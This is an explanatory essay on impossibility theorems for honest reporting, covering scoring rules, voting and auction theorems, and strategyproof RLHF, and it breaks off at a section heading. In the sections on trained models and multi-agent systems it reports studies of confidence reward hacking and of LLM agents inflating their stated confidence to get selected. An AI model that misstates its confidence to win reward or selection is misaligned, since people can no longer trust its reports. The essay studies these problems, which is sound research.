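# Impossibility theorems for honest reporting and what they imply for aligning AI

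## What counts as an honest report, and what does an impossibility theorem about it say?

An impossibility theorem for honest reporting is a proof that no rule of a given kind can make honesty the reporter's best choice while also achieving something else the rule's designer wants, such as an efficient outcome or a balanced budget. A reporter is anything that holds information and sends a message about it, such as a bidder, a voter, a weather forecaster or an AI system. The oldest of these theorems come from economics, where the reports are bids and votes, and from statistics, where they are forecasts. They are relevant to AI because developers train and test AI systems by grading their answers, and grades work much like payments.

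### Honest reports and true answers

A report is honest if it matches what the reporter believes or prefers, and true if it matches the world. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a football referee who relies on linesmen to judge whether a player is offside. The linesmen are right 99% of the time. If they wrongly signal offside and the referee believes them and calls it, the call is honest but false. If a bribed referee believes the player was onside but calls offside anyway, the call is dishonest, but it is true if the player really was offside. Someone checking these calls against a video replay would mark the honest one wrong and the dishonest one right.

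*The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in language models (the text-trained systems behind chatbots), uses separate prompts to distinguish lies from mistakes. One gives the model a reason to say something false, and another draws out what it believes. A statement that contradicts the model's belief counts as a lie, while a false belief counts only as an inaccuracy. Among models from early 2025, those trained with more computing power were more accurate but no more honest.

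The word "truthful" can be confusing because it has two senses. Friedl and colleagues call an answer truthful if it matches the world. Economists call a payment, voting or scoring rule truthful if the honest report is a best choice under it, and the theorems use this sense. Because the word describes the rule and not the reporter, someone can still lie under a truthful rule, at some loss to themselves.

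### Rules that make honesty the best choice

Erika owns a piano that is worth x to her and y to Peter, who would like to buy it. Neither knows the other's figure, so economists call each figure private information. The example comes from the Nobel Prize's *Asymmetric information and economic institutions* (2007), an introduction to mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to write rules for people who hold private information.

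Suppose both name a price, and if Peter's is higher they trade at the halfway point. With honest prices, every worthwhile sale would go through. But Erika does better by asking for slightly more than x. She loses only the sales where Peter's offer was barely above her own value, which would have earned her very little, and she gets a higher price on all the others. Peter has a similar reason to bid low. If each value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and both use linear bidding strategies, the best they can do is trade only when the piano is worth at least 1/4 more to Peter than to Erika.

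Erika's inflated price is a best response, meaning it serves her best given what she expects Peter to do. When everyone's message is a best response to everyone else's, the messages form an equilibrium.

Economists call a rule strategyproof if honesty is a best response whatever the other participants do. The standard example is the Vickrey auction, in which the highest sealed bid wins but the winner pays only the second-highest bid. Take a bidder who values a painting at 100. Bidding 120 instead of 100 changes the result only if the best rival bid lies between 100 and 120, and then the bidder overpays. Bidding 80 changes it only if the best rival bid lies between 80 and 100, and then the bidder loses a painting they could have bought for less than 100. A weaker property, honesty in equilibrium, guarantees that honesty is a best response only when the others are honest too. Prelec's Bayesian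 truth serum of 2004, which pays people for answers that nobody can check, has only this weaker property. As Neyman (2024) explains in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, it rewards people for predicting what others will answer and for giving answers that prove more common than the group predicted.

A designer cannot escape an impossibility theorem about honest reporting by tolerating exaggeration and correcting for it afterwards. Under the revelation principle, which Gibbard first formulated in 1973 and Myerson later generalised, any outcome that a mechanism reaches in equilibrium through exaggeration can also be reached by a rule under which people report truthfully. Suppose a mechanism has an equilibrium in which each person's message depends on their private information. People could instead report that information to a machine that sends the messages they would have sent themselves.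 If someone could gain by lying to the machine, they could also have gained by sending a different message in the original mechanism, so the original would not have been in equilibrium.

This makes impossibility proofs much easier. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved that no institution can guarantee every worthwhile piano sale while leaving both sides free to walk away and using no outside money. They only had to show that no truthful rule can do so.

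### Paying for a probability

A forecaster who states a 70% chance of rain is also reporting private information, but here the rule can use both the report and whether it rained. A scoring rule turns a stated probability and an outcome into a number. It is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score.

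The Brier score, which dates from 1950, charges the squared distance between the report and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes the probability is p and reports r expects to lose

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

The forecaster cannot control the second term. The first term is zero when r = p and positive otherwise, so the Brier score is strictly proper. A forecaster who believes the probability is 70% has an expected penalty of 0.21 for honestly reporting 70% and 0.25 for reporting 90%.

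The squaring matters. If the loss is the absolute error instead, the expected loss becomes p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r. This is linear in r, so it is lowest at r = 0 or r = 1. With the same belief of 70%, the honest report now has an expected loss of 0.42, while a report of 100% has an expected loss of only 0.30. Neyman describes the same rule as a payment to a meteorologist, who should then report rain as certain whenever they believe it is even slightly more likely than not.

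The logarithmic score charges minus the natural logarithm of whatever probability the forecaster gave to the thing that happened. It is strictly proper too, and far harsher on false certainty. The expected losses for a forecaster who believes 70% are:

| Scoring rule | Report 70% | Report 90% | Report 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Absolute error | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Logarithmic | 0.61 | 0.76 | infinite |

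A score can also be proper without being strictly proper. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gives the example of the zero-one score, which awards a point if the outcome the forecast ranked most likely occurs. Someone who believes an outcome has a 70% chance gets the same score whether they report 51% or 99%. Marking a language model's answers right or wrong has much the same effect, because it gives the model no incentive to misstate its best guess but also none to report its confidence honestly.

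All proper scores share a geometry, which Leonard Savage described in 1971 and Gneiting and Raftery later made rigorous. With the sign flipped so that higher is better, the expected score of a fixed report r is a weighted average of two payoffs, so it forms a straight line when plotted against the belief p. Each possible report has its own line. Under a proper score, honest forecasters are always on the highest line available at their own p. Their expected score, G(p), therefore follows the upper edge of all the lines, which is always a convex curve, one that bends upward. Conversely, any convex curve yields a proper score whose payoffs come from its tangent lines, and a strictly convex curve yields a strictly proper score.

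The picture also shows how much a forecaster expects to lose by misreporting. The loss is the vertical gap at p between the curve and the tangent drawn at r, which mathematicians call a Bregman divergence. For the Brier score, G(p) = p² − p and the gap is (r − p)², so a forecaster who believes 70% but reports 90% expects to lose an extra 0.04.

This gap grows very slowly near the honest report. Under the Brier score, shading a forecast by ten percentage points raises the expected penalty by 0.01, and shading it by one point raises it by 0.0001. Erika faced a similar tradeoff, in which a small lie loses almost nothing, so a modest gain from elsewhere can make it worthwhile. Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, treat the gap as a loss that the reporter weighs against any other gains from the report.

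Calibration is different from honesty, though people often confuse the two. Honesty concerns one report and the belief behind it, whereas calibration concerns a whole record of forecasts and outcomes. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance happen. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is calibrated, but they are being dishonest on mornings when the radar has already convinced them that it will rain.

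### The form of an impossibility theorem

An impossibility theorem shows that no rule in some class has all of several desirable properties. Each property is usually easy to get on its own. For example, *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) points out that a score that is always zero is perfectly truthful. But such a score is useless because it doesn't distinguish good forecasts from bad ones.

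Haghtalab and colleagues examined existing calibration measures, which quantify how far a record of forecasts is from calibration. They wanted a measure to be complete (the average error vanishes for correct forecasts), sound (it doesn't vanish for systematically wrong ones) and truthful. The usual measures were complete and sound but not truthful. Proper scores were truthful and sound but not complete, since someone who correctly gives 50% for every toss of a fair coin still has a Brier loss of 0.25 per toss because of the p(1 − p) term. These failures didn't prove that no measure could have all three properties, and Haghtalab and colleagues built one that does by requiring honesty to be optimal only up to a constant factor.

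A designer may also be able to avoid the result of an actual impossibility theorem by relaxing one of its premises. The designer can drop a required property or accept an approximate version of it. The rule may only need to work for some beliefs or preferences, or it may be able to use information that the theorem assumes is unavailable. Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on the case.

A proof that no rule is truthful for all beliefs shows only that each rule fails for at least one belief. The failure could be tiny, or it could arise only in a case that never comes up.

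### From incentives to trained models

These theorems assume a reporter who wants a good score. It isn't obvious that a language model wants anything, but the argument for applying the theorems to AI doesn't depend on whether it does. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, an evaluator (a person or a program) grades them, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes the aim as maximising expected reward. If a misreport scores higher on average than the honest report, training pushes the model towards the misreport, even if nobody, including the model, intends it. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* says more generally that we should expect whatever patterns of thought lead to behaviour that causes training to select those same patterns.

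Suppose the evaluator gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 on average, and an honest admission of ignorance earns nothing. Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a confidence q alongside its answer and combine the reward for correctness with a Brier term. In the simplest version, which subtracts the Brier loss, an answer with a chance p of being right has an expected reward of

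p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)².

The best confidence is q = p, and the best answer is the one most likely to be right, so the two aims don't conflict. But this balance is easily upset. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) covers a wider family of rewards, in which the bonus for a right answer can vary with stated confidence, and documents "confidence reward hacking" on practical datasets. Even a reward that avoids this conflict selects for confidence that matches the real success rate, which may not be what the model believes.

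Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, objects to the common view that trained models seek reward. Turner argues that reward shapes habits of thought during training, and that the finished model need not have reward as a goal. This is a good objection to claims about models' goals, but it is weaker against the claim that matters here, which is about the kinds of answers that training makes more common. It still exposes a gap between auctions and training. Friedl and colleagues note that an auction takes the bidders' goals as given and rewards them immediately, while training shapes the goals themselves. They add that developers hope the honesty will last into everyday use, when no reward follows, but a truthful rule in training doesn't guarantee that.

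Training may also miss the optimum. Under the Brier score, overstating confidence by five percentage points raises the expected penalty by only 0.0025 per question, and noise could easily hide a difference that small. Missing the optimum sometimes helps the developer, since a lie that is rewarded only in rare situations may never turn up during training.

A model may also have no stable belief to report. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked models 16 differently framed questions about each of 500 cases in three settings: screening for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf and predicting the results of social science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. If a model has something like a degree of belief, a single number per case should predict all its answers. For highly capable models it largely did,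 ranking unseen answers correctly about 80 to 95% of the time. It predicted weaker models' answers much less well. The probabilities that capable models stated were fairly good measures of the underlying number, but the number shifted as the models reasoned, so we may need to specify when a model held a belief.

In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) studied 12 models using probes, which are small classifiers that estimate from a model's internal activity whether it treats a statement as true, false or neither. The resulting probabilities were rarely fully consistent with one another, but modest adjustments (a median of 0.015 to 0.062, depending on the subject) were enough to make them so. Some beliefs held up much less well than others alongside the model's other commitments. Among equally strong beliefs, these fragile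 ones also changed more when a user pushed back, in 83% of the combinations of model and subject.

So the assumption that a model has a belief looks roughly right for strong models, and more so as models improve. But Smolin and Wilder infer the belief from the model's outputs, so even a strong model that misreported in the same way on all 16 questions would look just like one that sincerely believed the wrong number.

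## Can a group decide well and still make it best for everyone to state their preferences honestly?

No one can check a voter's stated preferences against later events, the way they can check a weather forecast. A rule for group decisions can therefore encourage honesty only through the option it picks and the payments it charges. Economists have proved that this is often not enough, and their best-known theorems cover votes, shared projects and sales.

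### Votes

Nine people choose between candidates A, B and C by plurality, so each votes for one and the candidate with the most votes wins. Four people rank them A-B-C, three B-C-A and two C-B-A. If everyone votes honestly, A wins with four votes, although five of the nine rank A last. The two supporters of C can do better by voting for B, who then wins by five votes to four.

Strategyproofness requires that no single person can gain by misreporting their preferences, and plurality fails that test too. Suppose one supporter of C has already switched to B, so that A and B have four votes each, and ties go to A. The other supporter of C, who prefers B to A, can then make B win by switching as well. If ties went to B instead, the first person to switch would have gained alone.

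The three supporters of B could reason in the same way and vote for C. But if both groups switch, C gets three votes, B gets two and A still wins. Conitzer and Walsh describe several problems with this guesswork in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*. A popular candidate can lose because nobody expects them to win, and the result doesn't show how popular they were. Well-informed voters also get more influence than others.

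Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and Satterthwaite (1975) independently proved a theorem about voting rules that pick a single winner from at least three candidates, don't use chance and let voters rank the candidates in any order. Every such rule has a dictator, whose first choice always wins, or has a candidate who can never win, or sometimes rewards a voter for misreporting their preferences.

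Two voters, Ann and Ben, are enough to show why. Suppose their rule is strategyproof and every candidate can win. If B wins an election and one voter then submits a new ballot that still ranks B above everyone it ranked above before, B must still win. Suppose C won instead. If the new ballot ranks B above C, a voter whose true ranking matched the new ballot would gain by submitting the old one. If the new ballot ranks C above B, the old one did too, so a voter whose true ranking matched the old ballot would gain by submitting the new one.

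So moving a winning candidate to the top of both ballots can't make that candidate lose, which means a candidate whom both voters rank first always wins. A candidate also can't win if both voters prefer the same rival. Otherwise, the candidate would still win after both voters moved that rival to first place, when the rival has to win.

Now suppose Ann ranks A-B-C and Ben ranks B-A-C. C can't win, so the rule must pick A or B. Suppose it picks A. If Ben moves A to the bottom of his ballot, C still can't win, because both prefer B. B can't win either, or Ben could have made B win by misreporting his original ranking. So A wins even though Ben ranks it last, which implies that A wins whenever Ann ranks it first.

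The same argument works for every pair of candidates, so whoever prevails in a conflict can always elect the candidate they backed. If Ben could always elect C, there would be no possible winner when Ann ranked A first and Ben ranked C first. So Ann must prevail in the other conflicts too, which makes her a dictator. Majority voting between only two candidates, however, is strategyproof. The last step of the argument fails there, since each voter might be able to elect A alone while neither could elect B alone.

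### Shared projects

Payments avoid the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem because they restrict people's preferences: everyone would rather pay less. But they bring a problem of their own.

Two neighbours are considering a project that costs 100. It is worth 70 to one and 60 to the other, so they should build it. Suppose they split the cost in proportion to the values they state. The first neighbour would pay about 54 if honest, but could claim 41, still get the project and pay only about 41. The second could similarly claim 31. If both do this, the stated values add up to 72 and they don't build.

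A truthful rule charges each neighbour the part of the cost that the other's stated value doesn't cover. The first pays 100 − 60 = 40 and the second pays 100 − 70 = 30. Each neighbour's report affects whether the project goes ahead but not the price that neighbour would pay. The first neighbour wants the project at a price of 40 if it is worth more than 40 to them, which is exactly when the two values add up to more than 100. Honesty is therefore best whatever the other neighbour reports. However, the payments raise only 70, which leaves a deficit of 30.

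The rule makes honesty worthwhile by giving each neighbour the project's entire net benefit of 30. The deficit arises because the project produces that benefit only once.

The designer can add a fee or a rebate for each neighbour, as long as it depends only on the other's report. Economists call the resulting rules Groves mechanisms. In *Characterization of Satisfactory Mechanisms for the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods*, Laffont and Green (1977) proved that no other rules are both efficient and strategyproof. The proof assumes that people can place any value on the project and that each person's total benefit is that value plus their money. In this example, a flat fee of 15 each would cover the shortfall. But if the project were worth only 20 and 10 to the neighbours, it would not be built and they would still pay 30 between them.

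No other choice of fees balances the budget in every case either. Let F be the first neighbour's fee, which depends on the second's value, and let H be the second neighbour's fee, which depends on the first's. Suppose the first neighbour's value is 70 or 20 and the second's is 60 or 10. The project is worth building only at 70 and 60, so the fees have to satisfy

F(60) + H(70) = 30,
F(10) + H(70) = 0,
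F(60) + H(20) = 0,
F(10) + H(20) = 0.

The first and last lines add up to 30 and the middle two add up to 0, but both sums contain the same four fees, so the four lines can't all hold. An efficient strategyproof rule will therefore sometimes need outside money or collect money that the group can't keep. A recent argument about false statements by language models applies this theorem to the components of a single model. The budget can balance if honesty only has to be best when everyone else is honest, but some people may then lose by taking part.

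### Sales

The third theorem concerns that last problem. In its example, Erika owns a piano worth x to her and y to Peter. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) ruled out fully efficient trade without a subsidy, even when honesty only has to be best in equilibrium. The result assumes that the two values are independent and that either person might value the piano more.

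The proof compares the profit Peter and Erika must be given to keep them honest with the total profit that trade creates. Suppose each of their values is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Under an efficient rule, Peter buys the piano whenever Erika's value, x, is below his value, y, which happens with probability y. If his value were higher by a small amount d, he could still behave as though it were y, and he would gain an extra d each time he bought. To keep him honest, the rule has to let his expected profit rise with his value at a rate of at least y. His expected profit can't be negative even when his value is 0, so it has to be at least y²/2, which averages 1/6. By the same reasoning, Erika's expected profit has to be at least (1 − x)²/2, which also averages 1/6. Together they need at least 1/3 on average, but the sales create only 1/6, so an outsider would have to supply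 the rest.

The loss from doing without a subsidy is moderate in this example:

| Rule | Average gain from trade | Share of maximum | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every worthwhile sale | 0.167 | 100% | Needs an average subsidy of 0.167 |
| Sale only if y exceeds x by at least 1/4 | 0.141 | 84% | Honesty is best only in equilibrium |
| Fixed price of 1/2, sale if both accept | 0.125 | 75% | Misses the most sales |

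The middle rule is the best possible without a subsidy, and it matches the result of the strategic halfway bargaining described earlier. The fixed price is strategyproof because neither person can influence it. A fixed price can do worse in other settings, but McAfee (2007) showed in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* that it loses at most half of the possible gains when the seller's median value is below the buyer's.

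Other ways around the impossibility theorems change their assumptions. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, drop the assumption that an extra pound is worth the same to someone however much money they have. They found that fully efficient trade is then possible if people's preferences don't respond too strongly to their private information. The paper also cites many results in which trade approaches full efficiency as the number of buyers and sellers grows.

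### Escapes for voters

The voting theorem also doesn't apply if voters' preferences have the right structure. Suppose A, B and C are low, medium and high tax rates. Preferences are single-peaked if each voter has a favourite rate and likes other rates less the further they are from it in either direction. All nine voters in the plurality example fit this pattern. The median rule orders their favourites from lowest to highest and picks the middle one. Four voters favour A, three favour B and two favour C, so the fifth favourite is B, which would also beat A or C in a head-to-head majority vote.

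Nobody can gain by lying under the median rule. A supporter of A is already on the low side of the middle, so reporting a lower position would change nothing, and reporting a higher one could only push the result further from A. But this depends on preferences being single-peaked, and real ones may not be. Someone might want either well-funded schools or no school tax at all, and dislike the compromise most. As Conitzer and Walsh point out, declaring such ballots invalid just forces those voters to misreport.

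Choosing the winner partly by chance can also make honesty best for everyone. Under random dictatorship, the organiser draws one ballot and elects its first choice. A ballot matters only if the organiser draws it, and an honest ballot then elects the voter's favourite. In the example, A wins with probability 4/9, B with 3/9 and C with 2/9, so B, the compromise that would beat both rivals, usually loses. Alternatively, the organiser could draw two candidates at random and hold a majority vote between them. Then B wins two times out of three, C wins otherwise, and A, the original plurality winner, never wins.

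Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, proved that any strategyproof rule that uses chance is a lottery over rules in which either only one person's ballot can affect the result or only two candidates can win. The proof assumes that voters may have any preferences and that honesty has to be best however strongly they hold them.

In a large electorate, honesty may be nearly optimal even under an ordinary voting rule, because one vote rarely changes the result. If 10,000 other people each choose between two candidates by tossing a coin, the chance of an exact tie is about 0.8%, and with a million people it is about 0.08%. But voters acting together can change the result by voting dishonestly. If 4,000 people ranked A first, 3,000 ranked B first and 2,000 ranked C first, C's supporters could elect B if more than 1,000 of them voted for B instead.

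Differential privacy, a standard developed to keep personal data private, gives a more precise version of the same protection. A rule meets the standard if changing one person's report can't raise the probability of any outcome by more than a small factor, e^ε. A lie then can't raise that person's expected benefit by more than the same factor, provided that no outcome has a negative value for them. One such rule gives a candidate with v votes a chance of winning proportional to e^(εv/2). If ε = 0.1, a lie can raise a voter's expected benefit by at most 10.5%.

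How well this rule decides depends on the size of the group. With nine voters, it is almost a pure lottery, in which A wins 35% of the time, B 33% and C 32%. With 4,000, 3,000 and 2,000 votes, A is practically certain to win. The protection against lying is also fragile, because if voters gain almost nothing by lying, they also gain almost nothing by being honest, and a small bribe or a grudge could be enough to sway them.

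Finally, a useful lie may be hard to find. Finding one is easy under plurality, but Conitzer and Walsh report that it is NP-hard under instant-runoff voting, which eliminates the weakest candidate in each round. This means no known method solves every case quickly. Useful lies may still be easy to find in a typical election, because NP-hardness concerns the hardest cases.

### Annotators who try to steer a model

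Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators compare pairs of answers, and the developer fits a reward function that predicts their choices and uses it to grade the model. When annotators disagree, this process is a group decision about how the model should behave. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes an earlier finding by Siththaranjan and colleagues that standard RLHF can amount to a Borda count, in which each ballot gives an option one point for every rival ranked below it. Annotators who understand this can have a reason to misreport their preferences.

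*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows how a single annotator could gain by lying. The paper assumes that people judge answers by features and give each feature a weight. Suppose two of the features are detail and warmth, and one annotator cares only about detail and another only about warmth. Answer a scores 1/2 on both features, while answer b scores 3/4 on detail and 0 on warmth. A method that maximises the total benefit picks a, which is worth 1/2 to each annotator. But if the first annotator pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like detail, the apparent total for a drops from 1 to 1/2, while the total for b stays at 3/4. The method then picks b, which raises the first annotator's benefit to 3/4 and cuts the other's to zero. A method that protects the worst-off annotator is vulnerable to the same kind of lie.

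In a more extreme example, one annotator lowers the group's welfare from near its maximum to almost zero. The annotator claims to care strongly about a feature that nobody cares about, such as bullet points, because the answer with the most bullet points also contains a little of what they really want. The example depends on everyone else having mild preferences, which add up to no more than what one annotator can claim. A lone liar would have less power over a large group with strong views. These examples are also constructed so that the liar knows exactly what to misreport. Real annotators may have no stake in the model's behaviour, or may not know how the developer will combine their answers.

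Even so, a developer who wants full protection has to accept a severe worst case. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a strategyproof RLHF method with k annotators can't guarantee more than 1/k of the best achievable welfare. They treat an election as a training problem with one answer for each candidate, so any strategyproof training method would give a strategyproof voting rule. Gibbard's results leave little besides rules that let one voter decide, rules that choose between two fixed candidates, and lotteries over such rules. Suppose ten annotators each have a different favourite answer, worth 1 to them and almost nothing to the others, and they all share a second choice worth 0.99 to each. The shared choice is worth 9.9 to the group, but letting a randomly chosen annotator decide would select one of the favourites, which is worth about 1.

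A better result is possible if the model can adjust each feature independently, so that, for example, adding detail never makes an answer colder. The algorithm estimates each annotator's weights separately and takes the median weight for each feature. Because the estimates are uncertain, it then picks the model that does best under the least favourable medians consistent with the data. With perfect estimates, the model would push a feature as high as possible if its median weight were positive and as low as possible if it were negative. Since only the sign of the median would matter, annotators would gain nothing by exaggerating a weight, for the same reason that they gain nothing by exaggerating under the median voting rule.

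With real data, estimation errors leave some incentive to lie. That incentive is at most of order κ√(d/n), where d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons per annotator, and κ is large if those comparisons reveal little about some of the models that training could produce. Halving this bound takes four times as many comparisons per annotator. With k annotators, the bound on lost welfare has one term of order √(d/k), which shrinks as k increases, and another of order k√(d/n), which grows. If the developer doubles the number of annotators, each has to make four times as many comparisons to keep the second term constant.

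The proof that the algorithm converges to the best model treats the median weight as close to the average when there are many annotators, which is right for symmetric distributions but not for skewed ones. Suppose 60% of annotators mildly prefer shorter answers, with a weight of −1 on length, and 40% strongly prefer longer ones, with a weight of +3. The average is +0.6 but the median is −1, and adding more annotators in the same proportions won't change either. The median resists exaggeration because it gives strong preferences no extra influence, even when they are sincere.

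### Menus and impact space

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) set estimation aside and look for the structure that all strategyproof alignment rules share. They summarise a model by its impact, a list of numbers recording how much its choices raise or lower each feature compared with choosing at random. A person's benefit is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by that person's weight for the feature. The achievable impacts form a convex shape called the impact space, so choosing a model means choosing a point in that space.

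A rule is strategyproof exactly when it gives each person their favourite impact from a menu that depends only on other people's reports. In a Vickrey auction, for example, rival bids fix a price that the bidder can only take or leave. The difficulty is that a single model has to give everyone their favourite impact from their own menu at the same time. Menus characterise strategyproof rules completely but don't provide an explicit list of them, and Wojtowicz and colleagues describe finding one as a long-standing open problem, even for simple lotteries.

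One useful family of rules is called voting by issues. Each question the model will face goes to a separate vote, and extra support for an answer can never make the model less likely to give it. Random dictatorship belongs to this family, and a developer can build it into a single model whose own randomness reproduces the lottery, at least to a close approximation. In the worst case, the loss of welfare is unlimited, because a majority with a weak preference can override a minority with a very strong one. But the loss was limited in four datasets of real human choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers.

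Much of this improvement over the 1/k bound comes from how the problem is set up. Each question has only two possible answers, and majority voting is already strategyproof with two options. A deployed chatbot chooses among an enormous number of possible replies, so the difficulty with three or more options could return. The results also assume that the chosen features capture what people care about and that the developer knows roughly which questions the AI will face.

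Wojtowicz and colleagues also help explain what counts as lying in ordinary RLHF. The usual statistical model assumes that people choose with some randomness, so an annotator who slightly prefers one answer might pick it 60% of the time. If the developer pools everyone's labels, that annotator gains by picking it every time. With ten equally weighted annotators, this could raise the model's chance of giving that answer by about four percentage points. But if everyone always picks the answer they prefer, no one can exaggerate further, and ordinary RLHF becomes strategyproof in the paper's two-answer setting.

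It is odd to call the consistent annotator dishonest, since they name the answer they think is better when asked. The theory counts this as a misreport only because it treats the frequency of their choices as a report of how much they care. Pretending to dislike warmth is different, because it means choosing answers the annotator likes less.

Developers could also use payments to encourage honest reporting. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes proposals to adapt the payments used in Vickrey auctions and Groves mechanisms to language model training. Kleine Buening and colleagues think such payments are often impractical.

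Another approach works if the developer can later find out who was right. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, study workers who judge claims, such as whether a road is congested, that sensors can check after a delay. Their method gives more weight to workers whose reports turn out to be accurate. They prove that honest reporting is then best for workers who want influence, and that the total extra error, compared with relying on the most accurate worker from the start, grows only with the square root of the number of rounds. Under the median rule, this error grows in proportion to the number of rounds, because the median never gives the best worker full weight. The method doesn't work for matters of taste, such as how warm a chatbot should be, because no later measurement can show which worker was right.

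### Honest annotators and honest models

All these theorems limit what developers can learn from people with a stake in the result, but they don't by themselves limit an AI system's honesty. A model is not voting when it answers a factual question, and whether its answer matches its belief is a separate matter from how the developer combined the annotators' preferences. Annotators could all honestly report that they prefer flattering answers, and so train a model to flatter. Conversely, an annotator who lies about liking bullet points may make the model less useful to everyone else without making it less honest.

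The theorems are relevant to AI honesty when AI systems replace the bidders or voters. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested agents that compete to have their answers selected. The experimenters fixed each agent's answer, evidence and initial confidence, then asked the same language model to report its confidence under different rewards. When the reward depended only on selection, reported confidence was 0.218 higher on average than under a neutral request, and 95.8% of eligible agents crossed the cutoff for selection. Adding a Brier score to the reward reduced the increase to 0.070, but 51.6% still crossed, because a small exaggeration barely worsens the Brier score and can be enough to get an answer selected.

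## Which parts of a belief can a score draw out honestly, and which can it not?

Someone waiting for a parcel may only want to know the average delay, the most likely delivery day, or how widely the delay could vary, rather than the probability of every possible day. Each of these is a feature of the courier's belief. *Elicitation Complexity of Statistical Properties* (Frongillo and Kash, 2015) calls a feature elicitable if there is a loss under which the feature's actual value is the single best report, whatever the courier believes.

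Squared error elicits the mean, and absolute error elicits the median. Absolute error did badly as a score for rain forecasts because the median of a yes-or-no outcome only shows which result is more likely.

### Variance

The variance, which measures how widely an outcome could stray from its mean, is not elicitable. The proof uses a condition that Osband found in 1985, which is that an elicitable feature must have convex level sets. This means that if two beliefs share the same value of the feature, a mixture of them must have that value too. Suppose a loss elicits the feature, and two different beliefs share the value r. Then r has the lowest expected loss under both beliefs. If the beliefs are mixed, as if a coin toss decided which one was right, the expected loss of any report is the average of its expected losses under the two beliefs. The best report is therefore still r, so the mixture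 must also have the value r.

Someone certain that an outcome will be 0 has a variance of 0, and so does someone certain that it will be 1. An even mixture of the two beliefs has a variance of 1/4, which breaks the condition. If a loss elicited the variance, it would have to be lower for a report of 0 than for a report of 1/4 when the outcome is 0, or the first person would have a reason to lie. The same would have to hold when the outcome is 1, because of the second person. But then a report of 0 would get the lower loss whatever happened, so someone who thinks the outcomes equally likely would also do better by reporting 0 than their true variance of 1/4.

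The designer can get around this by asking for two numbers, the mean a and the mean of the square b, and charging

(a − y)² + (b − y²)²

when the outcome is y. Each term is a squared error, so honesty is best for both numbers, and the variance is b − a². If the parcel is equally likely to arrive on time or ten days late, the honest reports are 5 and 50, which give a variance of 25. The drawback is that the score can't rank two couriers on their variances alone, since one might describe the spread better but lose on the mean.

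Frongillo and Kash call the number of reports needed to elicit a feature its elicitation complexity. They prove that the variance has a complexity of two, as long as the reports are identifiable, which roughly means that only the correct report makes some equation hold on average. (The mean is identifiable because the outcome y minus the report r averages zero only when r is the mean.) Without such a restriction, every feature would have a complexity of one, because a forecaster could encode an entire probability distribution in the digits of a single number. A designer can elicit any feature by asking for the whole distribution and calculating the feature from it, so the practical question is how much the reporter has to state.

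Extra knowledge can also reduce the number of reports needed. *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) points out that the variance can be elicited on its own if the designer already knows the mean is zero, because the variance is then the mean of the square.

### The likeliest answer

The mode, or most likely value, passes Osband's test but isn't elicitable for continuous quantities. Heinrich proved this in 2014 using distributions with a tall spike so thin that almost no outcomes fall inside it. Such beliefs are rare in practice, but Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler proved in *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?* (2021) that the mode isn't elicitable even if every belief is a smooth curve with a single peak.

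The proof uses beliefs that are almost flat. Suppose one forecaster thinks a delay could be anywhere between 0 and 10 hours, with a slight peak at 3, and another believes the same but with the peak at 7. The first must expect a lower loss from reporting 3, and the second from reporting 7. As the peaks shrink, both beliefs approach the same flat distribution, so the two reports must have equal expected losses under that distribution. Repeating the argument for every interval that contains both peaks shows that the loss can't depend on the report at all.

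Asking for a few extra numbers doesn't help either, because no finite set of identifiable reports is enough to calculate the mode (Dearborn and Frongillo, 2018, *On the Indirect Elicitability of the Mode and Modal Interval*).

For a finite list of answers, however, the zero-one score elicits the mode, and Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler note that it is essentially the only score that does. If the answer is a measurement, an evaluator can adapt this score by accepting anything within, say, half a unit of the truth. A forecaster then does best by reporting the midpoint of the one-unit interval they think is most likely to contain the truth, which is usually close to the mode if the interval is narrow. But a very narrow interval makes nearly every answer wrong, so the evaluator needs far more questions to tell good forecasters from bad ones.

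### How sure a forecaster is of a probability

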